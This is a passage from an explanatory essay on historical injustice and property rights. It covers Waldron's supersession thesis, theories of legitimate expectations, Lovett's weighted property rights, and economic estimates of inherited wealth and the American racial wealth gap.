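In the last case, the invasion helped create the need. Waldron accepts that the invaders may deserve less than other people, but their infant children have done nothing wrong and are just as thirsty.

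He bases the thesis on consistency. Whether it is fair to take a waterhole depends on how much water there is for everyone else. If circumstances affect whether people may acquire something, they must also affect whether people may keep it.

The same reasoning can count heavily against present owners. In the first version, G has a perfect title and still has to let others drink. In the second, the drought entitles F to a share of the water, but not to all of it. Suppose the waterhole provides 1,000 litres a day for 50 people from each group, so equal shares are 10 litres each. If F has been taking 900 litres, the drought entitles it to 500 of them, and it must still give up the other 400. A landowner whose family seized 10,000 acres can't justify keeping them all by pointing out that the population has grown. More people with nowhere else to go would be a reason to share the land, even if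 the family had bought it honestly.

Waldron lists several changes that might supersede an injustice, without claiming the list is complete. The most important is that many people now depend on the resource and have no practicable alternative. New Zealand's population is about twenty times what it was in 1840, and the descendants of European settlers, as a group, have no right to return to Britain. Farming, roads and cities have also transformed what the land can provide. The holders may become more attached to the land while the dispossessed build their lives elsewhere. Finally, rival groups may settle into a balance of power and agree to respect what each holds, as Hume imagined.

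Supersession may never happen, however long people wait, and Waldron thinks changes over time can even make an injustice worse. He considers it unjust that Israeli settlements were established in the territories Israel occupied in 1967. When he applied the conditions for supersession to them, he found the main one missing, because the settlers live within a day's walk of a state that would take them back. He thinks it undeniable that the presence of generations of Jewish settlers in Israel itself either was never unjust or has long ceased to be, since they have nowhere to return to. He treats the right of Palestinian refugees to return as a separate question and leaves it open.

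Supersession does not settle what the wrongdoer owes for the past. Caleb Harrison (2021) argues in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* that changed circumstances may defeat a claim to restitution, meaning the return of the thing itself, but not a claim to reparation for the wrong. Group G may have to share its water during the drought and still deserve reparation for the invasion. Waldron accepts that reparation is a separate question, and thinks apologies and at least symbolic compensation may be due to victims' descendants. He mainly opposes treating the original owners as though they had owned the land all along.

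A claim to restitution might also revive. If F's own waterhole fills up again, F no longer needs G's, and G can reasonably ask F to leave. Some philosophers call this dormant supersession, because the claim was only suspended. It fits Waldron's reasoning, since if a change in circumstances can suspend a claim, a later change should be able to restore it.

Critics who write about Indigenous peoples object that Waldron treats wrongs that governments are still committing as history. A state that is still breaking a treaty cannot defend its conduct today by pointing to population growth since 1840. Waldron's conclusion also depends on which changes in circumstances count. Far fewer injustices are superseded under a theory of justice that gives great weight to a people's relationship with particular land than under one based mainly on population and need.

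### Rewards for holding on

Waldron takes seriously the objection that if a wrong can become just once people have nowhere else to go, someone planning a seizure has a reason to bring their children and stay. He first answers that an unjust seizure should be stopped while it is happening and reversed as soon as possible afterwards. The prospect that it might become just in sixty years is no reason to tolerate it now. It may even be a reason to act faster, because the victims suffer from foreseeing that they will lose their claim.

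If nobody acts in time, a court could still ignore the changed circumstances and evict the settlers' grandchildren to discourage future seizures. Waldron compares this to hanging an innocent man to deter other people's crimes. If justice now requires the grandchildren to have a share of the land, evicting them as a warning to others would be unjust.

This reply assumes that people cannot adjust the requirements of justice to produce better results overall, a view Waldron acknowledges is open to dispute. Bentham judged laws by their results, so he could not give this reply. His argument about alarm already concerns incentives, so he would also have to count the seizures that a rule encourages. A generous rule of prescription makes honest owners more secure after a takeover but less secure before one.

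The political philosopher Margaret Moore has made a detailed case for protecting expectations about land. She argues that people have a strong interest in staying where they live because their relationships and projects depend on it. In her view, individuals have a right to go on living in their community, and groups have a right to occupy the area that their shared life depends on. Neither right extends to particular property. A rich man with a mansion and a fox-hunting estate may have a right to remain in the district, but his expectations do not entitle him to keep all the estate. Moore contrasts him with Sámi reindeer herders, who need much more land than most people but have fewer possessions and do not take more than a fair share overall.

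Moore's argument supports the claims of people who were on the land first as well as those who came later. Indigenous peoples in North America held land under unwritten rules and relied on those rules as much as settlers relied on deeds. When someone expels these peoples, the same interest in place gives them a right to return. But she thinks expectations can change with time and circumstances, so people who settled on stolen land may eventually acquire a right to stay.

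Moore hopes to discourage unjust settlement through institutions that prevent settlers from forming expectations. One critic argues that this fails, and that her theory favours settlers' expectations over those of the people they displaced. Such institutions do have a credibility problem. A government can announce that it will never recognise a new settlement, but settlers may expect a later government to relent once children have grown up there. If Moore is right about the importance of place, the later government will have a good reason to relent, and the settlers can foresee this.

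American courts have sometimes protected the expectations of settlers and their successors against tribes. New York State acquired most of the Oneida Indian Nation's land around 1800. In the 1990s the Oneidas bought some of it back on the open market and argued that it was again under tribal government and so exempt from city property tax. In *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled against them, citing their long delay in seeking relief and the expectations of the people who had come to live in the area. But the Court had confirmed only in 1974 that federal courts could hear the tribe's claim to the land. The Oneidas were also not asking to evict anyone, so the ruling is harder to justify as a way to keep people from losing their homes.

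### Duties of innocent beneficiaries

People can be allowed to stay where they are without being allowed to keep the profits of a theft. In a 2014 article, Butt defended the beneficiary pays principle, which holds that people who have gained from an injustice may owe something to its victims even if they did nothing wrong. The political theorist Robert Goodin describes this as a duty to disgorge the fruits of past wrongdoing, that is, to give up gains they should never have had. Disgorgement is less demanding than compensation, which covers the victim's whole loss and may far exceed what the beneficiary received.

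In the Reeds' case, the Coles paid the market price for the farm, so they gained little or nothing from the theft. The neighbour's son gained the whole price. If he invested it and left the money to his daughter, she is the one who has benefited and would have to repay it. The Coles could stay on the farm, so applying the principle can meet the victims' claim without displacing the people who most need security.

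The daughter is innocent, and asking her to return the money does not accuse her of anything, just as asking for a stolen bicycle back does not accuse the person who received it as a present. Her innocence is a good reason not to punish her or leave her worse off than if she had never received the money. If she has spent it in good faith on something she would not otherwise have bought, it would be harsh to make her repay it from her own earnings. A fair limit on what she must return would be the smaller of the gain she still has and the Reeds' remaining loss.

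Perez (2012), in *Freedom From Past Injustices*, is sceptical of making present citizens pay for what earlier generations did, and distinguishes sharply between people whom past wrongs have unjustly enriched and people whom they have not. This is a serious objection to a general tax, because many taxpayers are descended from victims of the wrong or from people who arrived after it. It is a much weaker objection to recovering an identifiable inheritance from the person who has it.

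The non-identity problem can also help beneficiaries. Without the theft, the neighbour's son might have married someone else, and his daughter would not exist. She can then argue that the theft did not make her better off than she would otherwise have been, but this does not give her a right to the money. If she had a stolen painting on her wall, its owner could reclaim it without showing how her life would have gone otherwise. The same reasoning applies to money she can trace to the sale of the farm, but it is less convincing for advantages such as a good school or a confident upbringing, which nobody can hand back. How far the principle reaches depends partly on how much present wealth comes from past wrongs, which is a question for economic historians.

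### Official claims for reparations

American politicians have relied on the argument from innocence. Senator Mitch McConnell used it in response to a congressional hearing on H.R. 40, a bill to set up a commission to study reparations for African Americans. He opposed reparations because the events were 150 years old and "none of us currently living are responsible" (Miller 2021). That is a reasonable objection to blaming individual citizens, but the claim for reparations is against the federal government, which has existed throughout. Governments pay their predecessors' debts, as Britain did with the money it borrowed to pay slave owners.

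During the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, members of Congress also proposed a commission on truth and racial healing. Representative Ayanna Pressley reintroduced H.R. 40 in 2025. That October, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law creating a Bureau for Descendants of American Slavery, whose tasks include deciding how to verify a person's ancestry.

Claims between countries have also advanced. The African Union made reparations for Africans and people of African descent its official theme for 2025. In April 2025, two hundred years after France imposed its indemnity on Haiti, President Emmanuel Macron announced that a joint commission of French and Haitian historians would study its effects. Neither Macron's announcement nor the California law included a commitment to pay anyone.

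## Protecting only legitimate expectations

The armed neighbour who drove the Reeds off their farm expected to keep it, and so did the Coles, who bought it honestly thirty years later. Few people think the law owed both the same protection. Defenders of security can treat the two differently if they hold that the law should protect only legitimate expectations, meaning those that pass some moral test.

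Protecting only legitimate expectations is the main attempt to save the principle from the entrenchment objection, but it faces a dilemma over how strict the test of legitimacy should be. If an expectation counts only when the owner would keep the holding in a fully just society, the test protects owners only where justice already entitles them to what they have, so their expectations seem to add nothing. If the test requires less than full justice, some owners will keep holdings that a just society would not give them, which is what the critics objected to.

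### Conservative and ideal justice

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, finds two divergent elements in the ordinary idea of justice, apart from reparation for injury. Conservative justice consists in observing laws, contracts and definite understandings, and in fulfilling "natural and normal expectations". Ideal justice concerns how a society should distribute freedom and all other benefits and burdens. If a landlord has always let widows stay on in their husbands' cottages, conservative justice supports letting a new widow stay even if she has no lease. Whether one man should own the whole village is a question of ideal justice.

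Sidgwick thinks ideal justice is harder to define than conservative justice, but conservative justice is also difficult to apply to legislation. He points out that the law is itself a main source of natural expectations, and that people naturally expect existing laws to continue because the law usually changes only a little at a time. Almost any reform will therefore disappoint a natural expectation. Anyone who proposes a test of legitimacy has to decide when ideal justice should override these expectations.

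### Rawls and expectations under just rules

The philosopher John Rawls tried to reconcile the two for a just society in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that people who take part in just arrangements acquire claims under the public rules, and that others must meet the resulting legitimate expectations. Matravers (2017), in *Legitimate Expectations in Theory, Practice, and Punishment*, explains this with the example of a brain surgeon. Some people would say her talent and hard work deserve a high salary. On Rawls's view, society has other reasons to offer it, such as getting talented people to train. Once she has trained in response to the offer, justice requires society to pay her.

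Expectations help determine what people are owed here even though the rules are just. A just society might have offered the surgeon £90,000 or £100,000, but once it has offered £100,000, it owes her that sum. Rawls also has an answer to Nozick's objection that maintaining a favoured distribution would require constant interference. Rawls's government sets the rules in advance and lets people keep what they gain under them. The drawback of this stability, as Matravers notes, is that the government can't cancel people's expectations whenever it prefers another distribution.

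In *Distributive Justice and Legitimate Expectations*, Buchanan (1975) doubted that Rawls could offer this stability. Rawls permits inequalities only if they do as much as possible for the worst-off group, and people learn only gradually which rules achieve that. If economists discovered that paying surgeons less and spending more on clinics would do more for the poorest, the old rules would be unjust, and the surgeons' expectations would, in Buchanan's words, "lose their legitimacy just as instantaneously". A surgeon who spent twelve years training would have no grounds for complaint, although she did everything the rules encouraged.

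Brown, in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, replies that Buchanan reads too much into Rawls, who said that expectations formed under just institutions are legitimate, but not that only those are. Rawls was also describing a just society rather than the reform of an unjust one. This is a fair defence of Rawls, but it does not settle what real owners may legitimately expect, since no society has been fully just.

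Bertram (2012), in *The problem of Rawlsian transition*, describes the opposite difficulty. He says that followers of Rawls tend to regard existing liberal democracies as unjust but legitimate, so people who obey the rules acquire valid claims. On this view, an incoming egalitarian government would wrong someone by seizing a yacht they had bought with lawful earnings. Bertram doubts that a government could bring about a just distribution within a couple of decades if it could change the rules only for the future. He also expects the richest 1 per cent to resist and investors to panic, which might force the government either to abandon its programme or to take property outright.

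One commenter on Bertram's post answered that the government could achieve any level of redistribution it wanted within a generation by taxing gifts and inheritances as income. Another, the writer Matthew Yglesias, pointed out that even a forward-looking tax upsets plans people have already made. An executive, for example, may have spent 25 years in a boring job in the hope of enormous pay at the top. Changing the rules only for the future therefore reduces but does not remove the conflict between reform and expectations.

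### Tests short of full justice

In *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice*, Meyer and Sanklecha (2011) consider an expectation they believe is unjust. People in industrialised countries expect to keep emitting greenhouse gases at roughly their present level, and have chosen careers and homes accordingly. In 2000 they emitted 11.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, compared with 2.1 tonnes in developing countries. Meyer and Sanklecha calculate that limiting warming to 2.0–2.4°C would allow each person only 0.6 to 2 tonnes, so industrialised countries would have to cut their emissions by 82 to 95 per cent.

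They first ask whether people have good grounds for the expectation. Someone who wakes up convinced that Austria is about to give him €50 million has no such grounds. They then ask whether a legitimate state's legitimate laws currently allow people to do what they expect to do. If so, the expectation is politically legitimate even though it is unjust. But the state can end that legitimacy by passing a legitimate law against the conduct.

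An heir to a great fortune would therefore have a legitimate expectation of keeping it until Parliament adopted a wealth tax, and would then lose that expectation to the extent of the tax. The test protects the fortune against theft but not against legislation. Since the entrenchment objection mainly concerns what legislators may change, anyone who accepts Meyer and Sanklecha's test concedes most of the objection.

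Meyer and Sanklecha distinguish whether an expectation is legitimate from whether people may morally act on it. A borrower might correctly predict that a forgetful friend will never ask for a loan back, but it would be wrong to take advantage of this. They provisionally accept any one of four excuses: that people could not have known their conduct was unjust, that reasonable people disagree about whether it is, that they had no morally better alternative, or that the alternatives were too burdensome for the good they would do. They think the first two mostly don't excuse high emitters, because the relevant science has been public since 1995 at the latest. The other two are more promising, since one person's emission cuts are very unlikely to affect the climate. An heir who learns that her fortune came from fraud would have a harder time using these excuses, because returning the money would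 directly benefit the victims.

Brown holds that an expectation about what a public agency will do is legitimate if and only if the agency was responsible for creating it and had already taken on the job of deciding the matter. The agency may have created it deliberately, by giving an assurance, or negligently, by failing to warn people that it was about to change its practice. Past practice alone can support an expectation of a fair procedure, but not of the benefit itself.

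For example, Trafford Council gave a woman money to pay for a relative's care. She asked whether she could employ her son, who lived in the same household. Council policy normally forbade this, but the council gave her no clear answer. By mid-2012 it knew she was paying him, yet it did nothing for a year and then gave her four weeks' notice that the money would stop. England's local government ombudsman found that she and her son had a legitimate expectation, which Brown would say the council had negligently created.

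Under Brown's test, an expectation can be legitimate even if the agency acted unjustly or beyond its legal powers. Stronger reasons can outweigh the resulting duty, but the government may then still owe compensation, early notice or an apology. The test offers little help to an heir who opposes a wealth tax, because governments seldom assure the rich that they will never introduce one. It offers more to settlers who bought seized land from a government that promised them secure title. Brown writes about administrators rather than legislators, but if his reasoning extends to such promises, the settlers' expectations are legitimate however the government obtained the land. That government could honour its promise by paying the settlers rather than letting them keep the land.

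Brown objects that an account based only on law would ignore people who have built homes on derelict land where, by custom, nobody evicts them. But these people also fail his own test if no public agency led them to think they could stay.

Matravers prefers to judge expectations case by case. He recalls John Mabbott, an Oxford philosopher who respected students' reasons for missing compulsory chapel but punished them because they had knowingly broken a rule. Matravers observes that if the college had announced it would burn absentees at the stake, the students would have expected that too, and it would still have been wrong. A clear, known rule is therefore not enough to make an expectation legitimate.

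Matravers compares two expectations that arose under apartheid in South Africa. A black man and a white woman who had consensual sex could expect prison, but their expectation gave the state no reason to imprison them. A black man whom police had disabled at a demonstration could expect a weekly welfare payment, and the state had an overwhelming reason to pay it, since he might otherwise starve. The same unjust government created both expectations, so its overall injustice cannot determine which expectations the state has reason to meet. Matravers suggests that rules violating basic rights create no expectations worth meeting, and that other expectations must be judged all things considered.

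These verdicts are sensible, but the method makes it hard for owners to know what they may keep. An heir would have to wait for someone to weigh all the relevant reasons, whereas Bentham wanted people to be able to plan. Matravers accepts that legitimate expectations alone may not help much in deciding particular cases.

### Managing change without a test

Green (2019), in *Who should get what when governments change the rules?*, rejects theories of legitimate expectations. He considers people who lose from new laws, such as coal workers and coal companies affected by climate policy. He argues that existing theories tend towards extremes, requiring the government either to exempt or fully compensate the losers, or to do nothing for them. He proposes weighing wellbeing and fairness, either of which may favour the old position or the reform. The result is often a middle course that gives people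 the time and abilities they need to adapt.

Under this approach, a 50-year-old miner might receive several years' notice, retraining and help with moving. A company that bought its mine when climate laws were widely expected would have a weaker claim. A billionaire facing a small wealth tax would probably need no help to adapt.

Green avoids the dilemma because he does not have to sort expectations into legitimate and illegitimate. A disappointed expectation can matter because of the harm it does, whatever its origin. But he still needs a standard of fairness. To decide whether the mining company should bear its loss, the government has to consider what the company could reasonably have counted on, which is close to the question the tests of legitimacy were meant to settle.

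### How strict theories leave people owning almost nothing

The same dilemma arises for ownership itself. In a historical theory like Nozick's, people own only what reached them through just acquisition and an unbroken series of just transfers. In an institutional theory, they own only what just institutions have assigned to them. Lovett (2023), in *Property and non-ideal theory*, argues that the historical theory permits redistribution and the institutional theory obstructs it. Philosophers usually think the reverse, as Nozick did about the historical theory and Murphy and Nagel did about the institutional one.

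He argues that both theories, taken strictly, imply that people own almost nothing. People have taken most land by violence at some point, and the problem extends to whatever comes from the land. If the iron in a car came from land stolen from Australia's first peoples, the iron belongs to them. A strict historical theory can't excuse a theft for being small or old, because a thief does not gain a right to an heirloom by keeping it for many years. The strict institutional theory fails because no country has fully just institutions. In the United States, for example, the richest tenth have 70 per cent of the wealth and the poorest half have practically none.

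Lovett thinks the conclusion that nobody owns anything is too absurd to accept. If it were true, a laptop stolen from you in a coffee shop would be no more yours than the thief's. Yet you would feel wronged and might ask armed police to get it back. Lovett treats such deep and widespread moral judgements as evidence against any theory that contradicts them.

Marxists may attribute these judgements to an ideology that serves the powerful. Lovett replies that one could explain away beliefs about promises and gratitude similarly. He adds that the !Kung, hunter-gatherers who do not accumulate wealth, also seem to recognise property in tools. This is good evidence that people can own tools and other personal things, but much weaker evidence that they can own billion-dollar shareholdings.

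### Rights that vary in weight

Lovett first tries to repair the institutional theory by dropping the requirement of justice, so that people own whatever the law gives them. But on that view, slaveholders in the American South would have owned other people and could rightly have reproached a slave for escaping. He concludes that some laws are too unjust to create any moral right.

Lovett next considers requiring institutions to be just enough, without being perfect, but this threshold is hard to set. American institutions did not become clearly just at emancipation, because freed people received no land and had to work for those who had enslaved them or rent land from them. Racial segregation followed, and after it ended in the 1960s, economic inequality grew rapidly. He thinks any date chosen as the point when Americans began to own things would be arbitrary.

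His solution is to let property rights vary in weight. The more just the rule that gave someone a holding, the weightier the right. It is a more serious wrong to violate a weighty right, and it takes stronger reasons to override one. A rule below some minimum level of justice creates no right at all. One can write this as:

w = k(J − J₀) if J is greater than J₀, and w = 0 otherwise

Here w is the weight of the right, J the justice of the rule that granted it, J₀ the minimum, and k a positive constant. The exact position of the minimum matters less than that of a threshold for full ownership would, because a rule just above the minimum creates only a very weak right.

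Lovett measures the justice of the particular rule rather than of the whole society. He imagines a freedman working as an artisan in the slave South. The society is monstrous, but anyone who steals his tools seriously wrongs him, and it would be perverse for slavery to weaken his claim to them. To judge a rule, Lovett holds everything else fixed and asks how much the rule contributes to injustice. A law that lets only property owners vote would do no harm if everyone had property, but it is unjust where many people have none.

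On this view, some unjust holdings remain protected, but less strongly. Matravers rejects the idea that reasons to meet an expectation should be stronger when the regime is more just. Lovett partly avoids this objection by judging individual rules rather than the whole regime.

### Why new wealth taxes still meet resistance

The revised theory protects the rich as well as the artisan, since the law also assigns Jeff Bezos his shares in Amazon. If the state seizes the shares, it infringes his right to control them. If it first changes the law to make itself their owner, it infringes his right not to have others transfer his property without his permission. Lovett concludes that a redistributive tax on existing wealth infringes property rights.

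Taxes already in force when someone acquired a holding are different, because the owner never had a right to hold it free of them. Owners' rights are an obstacle to new taxes, especially the wealth taxes that Lovett thinks a serious attack on inequality would need. New income taxes may also infringe the rights of people who are already rich. If Bezos wants to pay someone $100,000 for a job, an income tax prevents the worker from receiving it all. Lovett considers this less serious than seizing property.

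The obvious objection is that the law already gives the state power to introduce taxes, so owners acquired their property subject to that power. Lovett answers that some rights are essential to ownership, and that nobody owns a house if the state may take it at will. This is convincing about houses but much less so about a tax of 2 per cent a year, because an owner who pays it still controls the rest and knew that legislatures can pass new taxes. Lovett adds that even if the state now has unlimited power to take property, a later government could give that power up. But then the obstacle to a wealth tax would depend on what the law happens to provide.

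His obstacle also weakens with time. People who acquire fortunes after a wealth tax comes into force receive them subject to the tax. A tax that applied only to fortunes acquired after it took effect would not infringe anyone's existing rights on this ground, though it would raise little money at first.

Lovett does not think the obstacle is decisive. The state may override property rights to keep people from starving, and laws that create extreme inequality grant weaker rights because those laws are unjust. He believes that the United States should redistribute more, but that doing so still infringes the rights of those who pay.

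### The historical theory and compensation

Lovett repairs the historical theory by explaining how stolen things can become unowned. When the victim of a theft dies, the right to the stolen thing passes to whoever would have received it if the victim had still possessed it. Eventually it becomes unclear who that would have been. A man who lost land in Libya in the year 500 might have left it to his son, his daughter or a friend, and perhaps nobody ever knew which. The land then belongs to no one, and somebody can acquire it afresh. The present owner of a plot in Manhattan may therefore need a just chain of transfers going back only to the 1980s.

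Lovett holds that conquerors who killed the heirs and burned the records forfeit any right to acquire the land, but that their descendants do not. The conquerors themselves therefore can't profit in this way.

Acquiring land in Manhattan in the 1980s, however, would have left many other people worse off, because there was no equally good land left for them. Nozick allowed people to take unowned things only if this made nobody worse off. Lovett would let people take them even if others lose, but the takers would owe those others compensation, and he thinks this debt passes to each later owner. Poor New Yorkers would have the largest claims because they have few other places to live. If the state taxed the rich and gave the money to the poor, it would be collecting compensation the rich already owe.

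The compensation is for losing access to land, not for the original theft, so it would go to poor people generally, including those whose ancestors lost nothing, and might exclude a prosperous descendant of the victims. Lovett's account of how claims disappear also fits families better than peoples. A family may lose track of its heirs, but the Ngai Tahu still existed as a tribe when they pursued their grievance over the South Island.

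The size of the debt is uncertain too. To calculate it, one would have to guess what people would have done with the land if nobody had owned it. Inherited claims to reparations are hard to value because they require the same kind of guess.

Lovett prefers the institutional theory. Among the !Kung, he reports, men swap arrows, and an animal killed in a hunt belongs to the man who made the arrow, not the one who shot it. Lovett thinks the maker really owns the carcass, which is hard to explain unless property depends on a society's rules.

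### Tools, a fortune and a slave

The sliding scale gives clear results for two of these three holdings:

| Holding | Rule that granted it | Justice of the rule | Weight of the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker's tools | Law on buying and owning tools | High | Heavy |
| A large inherited fortune | Inheritance, company and tax law | Disputed | Uncertain |
| A slave | Law of slavery | Below the minimum | None |

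The worker keeps the tools even if the iron came from stolen land or the surrounding society is unjust, but the slaveholder has no right to keep slaves, no matter how much he paid or how long his family has relied on slavery.

The scale becomes vague when applied to the inherited fortune. Suppose J runs from 0 to 1, J₀ is 0.2 and k is 100. A right to tools that scores 0.9 for justice then has a weight of 70. The heir's right has a weight of 20 if the laws behind the fortune score 0.4, but 50 if they score 0.7. A case for a wealth tax with a weight of 35 would outweigh the heir's right at the lower score but not at the higher one. People would need to agree about the justice of inheritance to choose between the two scores, but that was the original dispute.

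They would also need to agree on which rule to judge. A rule that parents may leave property to their children seems fair when it covers a cottage, and less fair when it passes on enough wealth to influence elections. The ordinary law of personal property protects both a worker's hammer and company shares. If that law is unjust because it sustains great inequality, the worker's right to the hammer also weakens. Lovett seems to accept this when he concludes that American injustice weakens every American's property rights, but that conclusion is hard to reconcile with what he says about the freedman's tools. He could judge the law separately for small and large holdings, but he would then have to decide how large a fortune must be before a different standard applies.

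Lovett ties the weight of a right to the rule that assigned the holding to its present owner, so the right may also gain weight as the holding changes hands. When Parliament compensated slave owners in 1833, the rule it used was arguably very unjust. Their children received the money under ordinary inheritance law, which may be much more just. Unless Lovett also counts the rules behind earlier transfers, the heirs could have a stronger right than their parents, although nobody had done anything for the people their parents enslaved.

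Reliance plays no part in the calculation. Suppose two sisters inherit equal shares of an estate under the same law. One takes the farm where she has always lived and worked, and the other takes investments she has never looked at. The scale gives their rights the same weight, although only the first would lose her home and livelihood if the state took her share.

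## How much present wealth comes from inheritance, luck or past wrongs

Lovett's scale gives a large inherited fortune an uncertain weight, so the case for protecting existing holdings depends partly on how much wealth people inherit. The entrenchment objection depends more broadly on whether much of present wealth came from luck or wrongdoing. If almost everyone had saved what they own out of fair wages, protecting their expectations would entrench little that critics want to correct.

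### Why estimates of inherited wealth differ

In the 1980s, economists using the same American data gave very different estimates of how much wealth was inherited. Franco Modigliani, who thought that people save mainly for their own later years, estimated 20 to 30 per cent, while Laurence Kotlikoff and Lawrence Summers estimated 80 per cent or more. Alvaredo, Garbinti and Piketty (2015), in *On the share of inheritance in aggregate wealth*, attribute most of the disagreement to how each side treated the returns on an inheritance.

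Both sides began with an estimate of what Americans inherited in 1962 and assumed that inheritances had made up the same share of national income in other years. Modigliani then added up past inheritances, adjusting them only for inflation. Kotlikoff and Summers also added the return the money would have earned if the heirs had left it invested.

Let b be yearly inheritances as a share of national income, β total wealth as a multiple of national income, g the growth rate, r the rate of return and H the length of a generation. If these stay constant, the inherited share is:

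Modigliani: (b/β) × (1 − e^(−gH)) / g

Kotlikoff and Summers: (b/β) × (e^((r−g)H) − 1) / (r − g)

Alvaredo and colleagues take a country where people inherit 10 per cent of national income each year and total wealth is four times national income. With growth of 2 per cent, returns of 4 per cent and generations of 30 years, the inherited share of wealth is 56 per cent by Modigliani's formula and 103 per cent by Kotlikoff and Summers's. The second figure can exceed 100 per cent because that formula includes money that heirs have already spent.

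Modigliani's method has the opposite fault. The economist Alan Blinder pointed out that if a Rockefeller never worked and spent only part of the income from his inheritance, the method would count the rest as his own savings rather than as inherited wealth.

Alvaredo and colleagues prefer a method that compares, for each person, what they own now with what their inheritance would be worth if they had left it invested, and counts the smaller amount as inherited. Suppose that thirty years ago Ruth inherited £100,000 and Omar £50,000, and that an untouched investment would have tripled since then. Ruth has spent part of hers and now owns £200,000. Omar has saved from his wages and now owns £400,000. All of Ruth's wealth counts as inherited, along with £150,000 of Omar's.

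| Method | Inherited wealth | Share of their £600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Modigliani | £150,000 | 25% |
| Kotlikoff and Summers | £450,000 | 75% |
| Alvaredo and colleagues | £350,000 | 58% |

The individual method suits the entrenchment objection best, because it estimates how much of what people hold now they owe to their own saving. But it requires records of the same families over two generations, and few countries have good ones. For most countries the economists therefore use a simpler formula:

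φ = b / (b + (1 − α)s)

Here φ is the inherited share, s the share of national income that people save, and α the share of income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. The formula compares what people inherit with what they save out of wages. If b and s are both 10 per cent and α is 30 per cent, the inherited share is 59 per cent. The economists regard the result as a lower bound, because people who live only on wages tend to save less of their income than heirs do.

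### The inherited share since 1900

Averaged across France, Germany and Britain, the inherited share of wealth was over 70 per cent in 1900–1910. War damage, inflation and taxes between 1914 and 1945 destroyed many old fortunes, and by the 1970s the share had fallen below 40 per cent. By 2000–2010 it had recovered to 50–60 per cent and was still rising. For France, which has the best records, the individual method gives a higher figure of roughly 70 per cent for 2010.

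Modigliani may therefore have been nearly right about the decades just after the Second World War, when many families had recently lost their wealth and had to rebuild it from earnings. But those decades were unusual, so a defender of property who relies on them will overstate how much of today's wealth its owners saved themselves.

The American figures are much less certain. In 2012 only about one in a thousand people who died left an estate that paid federal estate tax, so tax records reveal little about ordinary inheritances. Surveys are also unreliable, because respondents typically report only 20 to 30 per cent of the inheritances and gifts that other data imply. Alvaredo and colleagues therefore give two estimates. If gifts between living relatives equal a fifth of bequests, the inherited share of American wealth in 2010 was close to the shares in France and Britain. If gifts have grown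 as they did in France and Germany, it was well above that of any European country they studied.

Other economists have found that inheritance accounts for a smaller share of wealth in the United States. Edward Wolff and Maury Gittleman estimated the share at about 20 per cent, but they relied on surveys, in which people under-report inheritances. Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh found that the 400 richest Americans on the *Forbes* list were less likely to have inherited their wealth than in the 1980s. However, *Forbes* may miss heirs, who tend to spread their money over many investments and avoid the press. Inheritance may also have become more important in the country as a whole but less important among billionaires.

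All these series end around 2010. They suggest that half or more of European wealth is inherited, which is enough to support the objection's premise about arbitrary holdings. They do not measure how much wealth is unjust, because they count a house that a nurse bought with her wages and left to her son in the same way as an inherited plantation built with slave labor.

### Country of birth

Omar's savings may also owe a lot to luck. If he works in Sweden, he earns far more than he would for similar work in Congo, so he can save more.

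Milanovic (2015), in *Global Inequality of Opportunity*, measured how much of the world's income inequality is associated with where people live. He divided each country's population into a hundred equal-sized groups by income and compared the average incomes of all the groups. More than half the variation depended on a person's country and how that country distributes income, two things individuals can hardly control. He concluded that individual effort or luck cannot play a large part in the global distribution of income.

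In a column on this research, *Income Inequality and Citizenship* (2015), Milanovic reports that country alone explains more than two-thirds of the variation between these groups. He also estimates that, compared with living in Congo, the poorest country in his data, living in the United States raises income by 355 per cent on average, Sweden by 329 per cent, Brazil by 164 per cent and Yemen by 32 per cent. In an interview with the think tank Demos, he attributed a smaller share of income differences to country, 50 to 60 per cent, and about another 20 per cent to parents' income.

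Few people choose their country. According to Our World in Data, 97 per cent of the world's population live in the country where they were born. Milanovic expects the income advantage of being born in a rich country to shrink, but he writes in his original VoxEU column, *Income inequality and citizenship*, that even a century of much faster growth in poor countries would not eliminate it.

These figures are for income, so they can't be added to the estimates of inherited wealth. But they show that the wealth people did not inherit is also partly arbitrary. A Swedish carpenter who inherits nothing and pays off a mortgage counts as a saver in the wealth statistics, but an equally hard-working carpenter in Congo could not have afforded the house.

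Milanovic's method cannot separate luck from wrongdoing. It would give the same premium whether a country had grown rich by inventing machines or by plundering its neighbours. Some countries are poorer because of documented wrongs, such as the indemnity that France imposed on Haiti, but the premium also includes everything else that makes one country richer than another.

### The American racial wealth gap since 1860

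The United States is a better place to look for the lasting effects of a wrong, because 89 per cent of Black Americans were enslaved in 1860 and could not legally own anything. In *Wealth of Two Nations*, Derenoncourt, Kim and colleagues (2024) estimated the ratio of white to Black wealth per person from 1860 to 2020.

No single source covers the whole period. The economists used the censuses of 1860 and 1870, which asked about wealth, and then tax reports from southern states that recorded Black and white property separately. For the 1930s they used *The Negro Year Book*, a series of reports on Black economic progress, and checked its figures against farm and housing values in the census. From 1950 they used household surveys. For most of the period they could only calculate white wealth by subtracting Black wealth from the national total, so "white" in their series means everyone who is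 not Black. This makes the recent racial wealth gap look somewhat smaller than it is.

| Year | White wealth per dollar of Black wealth |
|---|---|
| 1860 | $56 |
| 1870 | $23 |
| 1922 | $11 |
| 1930 | $9 |
| 1950s | $7 |
| 2020 | $6 |

Slaveholders' loss of their property in people explains only part of the fall in the ratio of white to Black wealth per person after 1860. Enslaved people made up about 15 per cent of the country's recorded wealth. Excluding that property lowers the 1860 ratio from 56 to 1 to 47 to 1, which accounts for 9 of the 33 points by which the ratio fell. Southern land also lost value, and Black wealth per person tripled, from about $13 to $39.

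To find out how much the starting point mattered, Derenoncourt and colleagues simulated what would have happened if Black and white Americans had been equally able to build wealth after 1870. In their model, each group's average wealth W changes from one year to the next as follows:

W(next year) = (1 + q) × (W + sY)

Y is income per person, s is the share of income saved, and q is the yearly rise in the value of what people own. The economists assumed that Black and white Americans both saved 5 per cent of their income and that what they owned rose in value by 1 per cent a year. They started with the actual gaps of 1870, 23 to 1 in wealth and 3.6 to 1 in income, and let incomes grow at their historical average rates, 2.3 per cent a year for Black Americans and 2 per cent for white Americans.

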